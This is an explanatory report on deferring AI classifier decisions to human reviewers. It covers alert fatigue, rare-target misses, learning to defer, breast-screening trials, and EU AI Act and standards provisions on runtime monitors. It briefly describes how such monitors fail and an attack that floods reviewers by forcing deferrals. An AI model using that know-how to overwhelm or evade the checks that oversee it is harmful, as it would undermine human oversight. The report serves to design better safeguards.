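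Much of the evidence on ignored warnings comes from medicine, where software warns doctors about risky prescriptions. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies and found that doctors overrode 46.2% to 96.2% of these alerts. Depending on the study, expert reviewers judged 29.4% to 100% of the overrides appropriate, for example because the patient had already tolerated the drug.

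An override rate is therefore a poor measure of harm. In one intensive-care study in the review, doctors overrode 93% of dose alerts, but 88.8% of those overrides were appropriate, so they wrongly dismissed only about 10% of all alerts. In a study of dose alerts for patients with kidney problems, doctors overrode 78.2%, but only 29.4% of those overrides were appropriate, which implies they wrongly dismissed about 55% of all alerts.

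*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) tested possible causes of alert fatigue using the records of 112 primary-care clinicians. These clinicians had received almost 1.3 million reminders about recommended care over three and a half years. For each additional reminder per visit, they were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder. At that rate, a clinician who accepts 20% of reminders when there are three per visit would accept about 10% when there are five. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient.

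The number of patients or visits made no difference. Acceptance of new reminders also did not decline steadily in the months after their introduction. This contradicts the common view that overriding becomes a habit over time, which appears in *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*. The study was observational, so clinicians who received more reminders may have differed in other ways.

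These alerts interrupt doctors who are busy with something else, whereas reading a rejected film is a radiologist's job, so the results may not carry over fully. They still suggest that a trigger's designer should cut pointless handovers, such as repeated questions about the same case, before assuming that more staff will solve the problem.

### Missing problems that are rare

People also miss more targets when targets are rare. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes a laboratory experiment in which volunteers searched images for a target. They missed 7% of targets when 50% of the images contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did.

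Trained radiologists show the same effect. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, researchers added 50 mammograms showing cancer and 50 normal ones to a clinic's ordinary work, where about 1% of cases were cancers. Radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers in the clinic, but 12% when they read the same cases in a test where half showed cancer. Lack of effort is an unlikely explanation, because they did worse when they believed the patients were real.

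A reviewer is in a similar position when only one in 54 of a novelty detector's alarms is correct, as in the earlier base-rate calculation. Making a trigger more sensitive can then add a lot of work for no benefit. Suppose a stream of cases contains 100 serious problems, and the reviewer misses them at the rates from the laboratory experiment.

| Trigger | Cases handed over | Serious problems among them | Share the reviewer misses | Problems found |
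|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 800 | 80 (10%) | 16% | 67 |
| Sensitive | 9,500 | 95 (1%) | 30% | 67 |

The sensitive trigger sends the reviewer 15 more of the problems, but the reviewer finds no more problems in total and has to read 8,700 extra cases. Miss rates in practice will differ from those of laboratory volunteers, so a hospital would have to measure its own.

*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* says earlier research found the effect hard to remove. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cancers among the real cases to keep readers alert did not detect more cancers than having two people read each case.

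### How accurate people are on deferred cases

A reviewer's accuracy on past cases may not predict their accuracy on rejected ones, because the rejected cases may be harder and people may behave differently when they know that a model has abstained. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, tested this with photographs from automatic wildlife cameras in the Serengeti. They recruited 198 people online and asked each of them to judge whether an animal was present in 80 images on which a model had abstained. They chose the images so that the model's own prediction was right for exactly half.

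Each participant saw 20 images under each of four conditions: told nothing about the model, told that it had deferred, told its prediction, or told both. With no information, participants were right 58.4% of the time. Telling them only that the model had deferred raised this to 61.9%, perhaps because they expected a difficult image and concentrated harder.

Showing the model's prediction made people less accurate. Accuracy averaged 57.8% across the conditions that showed it and 60.2% across those that didn't. The drop came from images the model had got wrong, on which participants who saw only the prediction were right 41.9% of the time, compared with 50.6% in the other three conditions. Correct predictions helped less than wrong ones hurt, because people already tended to agree with the model when it was right.

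People and the model also found the same images hard. Without seeing the model's prediction, participants were right on 66.3% of the images it had classified correctly and 50.5% of those it had got wrong, which is no better than guessing. A human backup is least useful when its errors overlap with the model's, as they did here.

Individual volunteers labelling the wider Serengeti collection were right 96.1% of the time. That figure isn't directly comparable, because the test used different people and deliberately difficult images. But it shows why a backup's accuracy on ordinary cases can be a poor guide to a system's total error when the backup receives only the hard ones.

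Bondi and colleagues don't expect these exact effects to hold for other tasks. Two wildlife experts who took the same test also did better when told the model had deferred, though the other effects differed somewhat. A hospital could run the same comparison on the films its model rejects before deciding what to show its radiologists.

### Learning to defer

An ordinary confidence threshold is based only on the model's chance of being wrong. But a handover is worthwhile only if the backup is more likely to be right, as the earlier example of small and large language models showed. Learning to defer accounts for this during training by using the person's past errors as well as the model's. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel proposed it in 2017, and Mozannar and Sontag developed a widely used version in 2020.

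Their version needs past cases with both the correct label and a person's answer. The network has one output for each label and an extra one for "defer", and the probabilities of all these outputs add up to 1. For each training case, the loss is

−log p(correct label) − m · log p(defer)

where m is 1 if the person was right and 0 if not. Over many similar cases, the loss is lowest when each label's output is proportional to how often that label is correct, and the "defer" output is proportional to how often the person is right.

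Suppose 70% of the films of a certain kind are normal and 30% are abnormal, and the classifier can't tell which are which. The table shows the ideal outputs for two radiologists.

| Radiologist's accuracy on these films | "Normal" | "Abnormal" | "Defer" | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 39% | 17% | 44% | Defer |
| 60% | 44% | 19% | 38% | Answer "normal" |

In both rows, the classifier alone would be 70% confident, so a confidence threshold would treat the films the same. The trained network defers only if the radiologist is more likely to be right than the classifier.

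The method depends on the reviewer and their accuracy staying the same. The hospital needs new data when a radiologist leaves, and a radiologist's past readings may not reflect how well they read at the end of a long shift. Bondi and colleagues add that earlier work on learning to defer did not model how the handover itself affects people's accuracy.

This basic rule also doesn't account for workload, because it hands over every case on which the person is even slightly better. Bondi and colleagues therefore limited the share of cases their system could defer. The system deferred whenever the model's score fell between two cut-offs, and they tried many pairs of cut-offs to find the most accurate one within the limit. On the wildlife images, the model alone was right 97.2% of the time, and a perfect choice between the model and the volunteers would have been right 99.4%. They chose to defer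 1% of images, which they expected to be more accurate than using either the model or the volunteers alone.

When only a few cases can go to human reviewers, the system should send the ones where review is expected to improve accuracy most, which are not always the ones the model is least sure about.

A limit set using past data controls only the average workload. If the cut-offs stay fixed, a blackout or a new disease can still push many more cases between them. An alternative is to limit each batch. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves et al., 2024) estimates each person's chance of error on each case, then assigns the whole batch so that nobody exceeds a set number. In tests with simulated fraud analysts, this cut the cost of errors by an average of 8.4% compared with simpler methods. But when too many cases need a person, a batch limit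 keeps the queue short by returning some of them to the model, which has to answer even when its confidence is low, so the system makes more mistakes.

### Evidence from breast screening

The best evidence that software and people can share cases safely comes from breast screening. The developers of CoDoC, the system described earlier that chooses between a model and clinicians, estimated in *Nature Medicine* in 2023 that it would cut clinicians' workload by 66%. The estimate assumes that clinicians would read each mammogram as accurately as they did in the ordinary mix of cases, even though the third left to them would include many doubtful ones.

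Prospective studies avoid that assumption because they measure what radiologists do when the software is in use. The largest randomised one is the Swedish MASAI trial, with about 106,000 women. In the comparison group, two radiologists read each examination, as is usual in Europe. In the other group, software scored each examination from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read each examination that scored 10, and one read each of the others. The radiologists in this group could also see the software's results.

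Hernström and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2025 that the software group had 6.4 cancers detected per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the other group. The software group had only slightly more false positives and needed 44% fewer readings, about 61,000 compared with 110,000.

Some of the extra cancers found at screening might never have caused harm, so finding more doesn't by itself prove that fewer were missed. A follow-up by Gommers and colleagues, published in *The Lancet* in 2026, therefore counted interval cancers, which are found between screenings. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the software group and 1.76 in the other group. The difference was small enough to be due to chance, but the result met the trial's goal, which was only to show that the software group would not do meaningfully worse.

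The German PRAIM study, which Eisemann and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, followed 463,094 women at 12 screening sites. The software labelled clearly normal examinations as normal and warned radiologists when they were about to dismiss one it had rated highly suspicious. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it. The warning appeared in about 1.5% of examinations and led to 204 cancer diagnoses, or roughly one for every 19 warnings. Radiologists chose when to use the software, so the two groups may have differed in ways the analysis could not fully correct for.

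In both studies, at least one radiologist read every examination. The results support using software to direct human attention, but neither study tested a system that reports normal films by itself.

Their workload was also unusually predictable. Clinics book screening appointments in advance, and a result can wait for days, so neither study tested a surge like the one in San Francisco. In MASAI, the workload could rise no higher than two radiologists reading every examination, which was the normal arrangement before the trial. A clinic has this protection only if it keeps enough staff for double reading. If it cuts staff in line with the 44% saving, a fault that sends every examination to two readers would multiply the remaining readers' work by 1.8. Readers who had been busy two-thirds of the time would then receive about 20% more examinations than they could handle.

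## What the EU AI Act and technical standards ask of runtime monitors

A company that sells the X-ray system in the EU will have to show that the system meets the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, and technical standards describe ways to do so. Several of these documents mention runtime monitors, which decide whether to use a model's answer, but most describe them as one option among others.

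### Article 15 and recital 75

Article 15(4) of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment. Providers may achieve this through redundancy, which may include backup or fail-safe plans. A provider can therefore comply without a backup if other measures make the system resilient enough.

Recital 75 comes closer to describing a trigger, giving the example of a mechanism that safely interrupts a system when certain anomalies occur or when the system operates outside predetermined boundaries. Recitals help courts interpret a law but don't create duties. The example fits a novelty detector better than a confidence threshold, so a system could follow it and still miss a small tumour on an ordinary X-ray.

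Neither text names a detector, a metric or a maximum error rate, and neither sets a standard for the backup. Article 15(3) requires providers to declare their system's accuracy in the instructions for use, but doesn't explain how to count the cases that the system hands over. In the first section's example, a classifier answered 80% of films with a 2% error rate and would have got 15% of the rest wrong. Its provider could declare any of three figures:

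| What the figure covers | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The films the classifier answers | 98% |
| The classifier on all films | 95.4% |
| The classifier plus a radiologist who misreads 5% of the referred films | 97.4% |

A hospital comparing two products needs to know which figure each provider used, and at what coverage.

Article 15(5) requires high-risk systems to resist outsiders who try to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the safeguards must address inputs designed to make the model err, which describes evasion well. Forced triggering isn't among the listed attacks, since it doesn't require the model to make a mistake. But an attacker who floods the radiologists with rejected films alters the system's performance, so the general duty probably covers forced triggering too.

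Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to notice anomalies, disregard or reverse an output, stop the system safely, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too much. Article 26 requires the hospital to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article sets a staffing level or a response time, so a hospital must work out whether its radiologists could handle a surge.

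### When the requirements apply

These requirements are not yet in force for high-risk systems, because Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed them. Stand-alone systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, must comply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). Systems built into regulated products must comply from 2 August 2028. An X-ray classifier normally counts as a medical device, which would put it in the second group.

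Cars and aircraft come under separate EU safety laws, and Article 15 doesn't apply to them directly. Instead, the Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new rules under those laws. The industry's own standards therefore matter more for a driverless car or an air taxi.

### Spain's guideline on backup plans

AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervisory agency, has published a non-binding guideline on robustness that is more detailed than the Act. It recommends that a high-risk system be able to detect when it is operating outside its intended domain. When robustness is compromised, the system should alert the people responsible, and if nobody responds within a set safe time, it should be able to shut itself down. The provider chooses the minimum acceptable values for its robustness metrics. If the provider can't guarantee those values, it has to give users a way to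 alert a human operator or interrupt the system.

Shutting down after an unanswered alert works for the X-ray system because the films can go back to the ordinary queue. It works less well for a moving car, where waiting for an answer may be safe for less than a second.

The guideline's chapter on redundancy and backup plans is mostly about keeping the service running. Providers should make automatic copies of data, models and logs, plan for these components to fail safely, and supply tools to restore them. AESIA's example is a system that looks for false reports to the police and runs in several data centres, so that a fault in one doesn't stop the service. These measures protect against broken hardware and lost data, but not against the model's own errors, because every copy of the model shares them.

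Another of AESIA's examples looks more like a fallback trigger. A system that ranks employees for promotion lists everyone with less information on file than average, so that staff can check those records. If nearly all the records are complete, the list will contain only the few with gaps, but if the amount of information varies evenly around the average, staff will have to check half of all records.

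AESIA also suggests estimating a classifier's accuracy from its confidence when the correct answers aren't available. Similar methods did badly on chest X-rays of ill women in the tests described earlier, so a provider should check such estimates against some real diagnoses.

### Monitoring in ISO/IEC TR 5469

Functional safety is the branch of engineering concerned with systems that must work correctly to prevent harm, such as emergency brakes. ISO/IEC TR 5469:2024 discusses how to use AI in such systems, and the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reproduces it unchanged. One design in the ISO/IEC report pairs an AI component with a non-AI backup, such as a simpler controller or a switch that cuts the power. Clause 10.2.2 describes three things a monitor can check to decide when to switch to the backup.

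| What the monitor checks | Example in the X-ray system | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The input | Whether a film fits the training data | Simple limits miss gaps in the data |
| The output | Whether a second model gives the same answer | The second model may make the same mistake |
| The model's internal state | Its neuron activations or an uncertainty score | The model can be confident and wrong |

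Checking each input measurement against its own limits can miss unusual combinations. Suppose the training films show patients with chests 15 to 30 cm thick, taken at X-ray doses of 1 to 4 units. Thin patients always received low doses and thick patients high ones. A film of a 16 cm chest taken at 4 units passes both limits, though the classifier has never processed anything like it. An image has thousands of pixel values, so far more unfamiliar combinations can pass. The clause therefore suggests anomaly detection in some cases, with the method chosen to suit the data.

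Monitoring the output can catch errors on familiar inputs, which input monitoring can't catch, as well as errors on unfamiliar ones. For a moving machine, the monitor must also switch control to the backup while the backup can still bring the machine to a safe state, as in the Simplex designs.

For internal monitoring, the clause lists Bayesian neural networks, dropout, ensembles and softmax outputs as sources of uncertainty scores. It warns that classifiers often fail silently, giving wrong answers with high confidence. This can happen on inputs far from the training data or after a very small change to a familiar input. The clause calls for careful calibration of confidence scores, but a fallback trigger also needs a score that ranks cases well.

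A developer designing a monitor should also consider four questions:

- Which types of fault does it detect?
- How do those faults show up at run time?
- How do different monitors perform on benchmarks?
- What will the system do after detecting a fault, and does that also avoid the hazard?

The last question would have mattered most for Cruise, whose car used the wrong fallback after its collision. The benchmark question has no general answer because the best detector depends on the classifier and the test.

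If a monitor itself uses AI, the developer has to consider how independent it is of the main model. In one of the clause's examples, a simpler network is trained on the main model's outputs, with labelled data, to predict how far to trust them. If neither network learned to recognise small tumours, the monitor will probably fail to flag the main model's mistakes. A later clause on redundancy suggests using different teams, training data, labelling rules and sensors, but neither clause specifies how much independence is enough.

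TR 5469 sets no error rate either. It advises that statistical testing can't give developers a hard upper limit on a model's errors, only a confidence interval, which is valid only if the test data resemble the data in use. It also recommends testing rare but dangerous events more often than they occur. This provides more evidence about those events, but the developer must then reweight the results to estimate an overall error rate. Suppose a model gets half of the knee films and 1% of the chest films wrong. If a tenth of the test films show knees, its error rate is 5.9%, but in a hospital where one film in 1,000 does, it is about 1.05%.

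TR 5469 is a technical report, so it contains no requirements, but its planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, Part 1 sets requirements for using AI within safety functions and for using safety functions without AI to keep an AI system safe. Part 3 will give examples, and comments on its committee draft closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISS's *ISO/IEC CD TS 22440-3*. Luxembourg's standards portal still listed the whole series as under development in July 2026 (Portail Qualité, *AI Act and Standardization*, 2026).

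### Standards for cars and aircraft

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers the "safety of the intended functionality" of road vehicles, meaning safety from hazards that arise even though nothing has broken, for example when a camera fails to pick out a pedestrian against a low sun. Developers have to look for conditions that could trigger such hazards, reduce the risk, and show that the remaining risk meets their acceptance criteria. They can reduce it by improving the sensors, restricting where the function operates, or handing control to the driver.

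Some of these measures depend on a monitor, though the standard doesn't require one for every neural network. For example, a function restricted to dry roads needs a way to recognise rain. The developer has to choose and justify the acceptable level of risk. Patel and Jung likewise chose their own limits on wrong detections in their LiDAR study, ranging from 0.01% to 10%.

ISO/PAS 8800 (ISO, 2024), a specification for AI in road vehicles, builds on ISO 21448 and on ISO 26262, the standard for faults in vehicle electronics. To claim conformity, a developer must meet its requirements, but these concern the safety process. The developer's safety analysis determines whether a particular car needs a runtime monitor and how good the monitor must be.

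The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) comes closest to asking for an OOD detector. Its 2024 concept paper on machine learning covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them. One objective is for the system to monitor whether its inputs stay within the range and distribution for which its performance is assured. A distribution check could catch a thin patient with a high dose, which a range check would miss because each value is normal on its own. Another objective is for the system to indicate how much confidence to place in its output. Which objectives apply depends on the system's role and how critical it is. The paper is guidance, not law, but in November 2025 EASA proposed formal specifications for trustworthy AI in its Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07.

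EASA's approach also limits what the monitor has to do. No detector can catch every possible shift, but an applicant who has defined the operating conditions can at least test the monitor against likely departures from them, such as fog or an unusual runway.

The German specification DIN SPEC 92005 (2024) covers uncertainty quantification in machine learning. It can help a developer choose and document an uncertainty method, but its use is voluntary, and a DIN SPEC requires less agreement than a full standard. The international ISO/IEC 24029 series covers assessing the robustness of neural networks, with one part on statistical methods. It does not cover deciding whether to use a particular answer.

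| Document | Status | Runtime monitor | Who sets the performance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | Law, not yet applicable | Not explicitly required | The provider, who must declare accuracy |
| AESIA's guideline | Non-binding advice | Recommended | The provider |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Technical report | Described as one option | The developer |
| ISO 21448 | Voluntary standard | One possible measure | The developer |
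| ISO/PAS 8800 | Voluntary specification | Depends on the safety analysis | The developer |
| EASA's concept paper | Guidance | An objective for many systems | The applicant, subject to EASA's agreement |

None of these documents sets a detection rate, false-alarm rate or maximum selective risk that every monitor must meet. A single number would make little sense across uses as different as sorting X-rays and landing an aircraft. The developer usually proposes the required values for a system, so an assessor has to check whether they are strict enough as well as whether the system meets them.

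### The European draft standards

More detail on Article 15 should come from harmonised standards. If a provider follows a standard listed in the Official Journal of the European Union, authorities presume that the provider's system meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The European Commission has requested such standards in ten areas, including accuracy, robustness and human oversight, according to its *General FAQ*.

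Work on the standards is late. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC, the two standards bodies responsible, agreed to have a small group of experts finish six of the most delayed drafts. They aimed to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026 (*Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025).

The drafts most relevant to runtime monitors belong to the prEN 18229 series, which had two parts in February 2026 and now has five. In the February version, described in ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), Part 1 combined logging, transparency and human oversight, and Part 2 covered accuracy and robustness.

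| Part | Subject | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Logging | Sent out for public comment on 28 May 2026 |
| 2 | Transparency | Draft edition dated January 2027 |
| 3 | Human oversight | Under development in July 2026 |
| 4 | Accuracy | Project began on 4 August 2026 |
| 5 | Robustness | Project began on 4 August 2026 |

Robustness is therefore in Part 5, according to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*. DIN's catalogue entry for Part 2 still has the old title, "Accuracy and robustness", but its summary describes a standard on transparency. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* uses the new title. AESIA's guideline, which predates the change, describes Part 2 as the future main standard for assessing robustness, so a provider who follows it today will get the wrong document.

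A related draft, CEN's *prEN 18282* (2026), covers cybersecurity, so it is relevant to the attacks in Article 15(5). It went out for comment in May 2026.

Part 5 may not be ready when the law starts to apply. The project for Part 2 began in September 2025, about 16 months before the date on its draft edition. At the same pace, a draft of Part 5 would appear around December 2027, when stand-alone systems have to comply. The draft would then still have to go through comments and a vote. It could come sooner, because the experts had already written a combined text on accuracy and robustness by February 2026. A setback also need not take long to fix. The standard on quality management failed its first vote in January 2026 and drew 1,288 comments, but Portail Qualité listed it as published by July.
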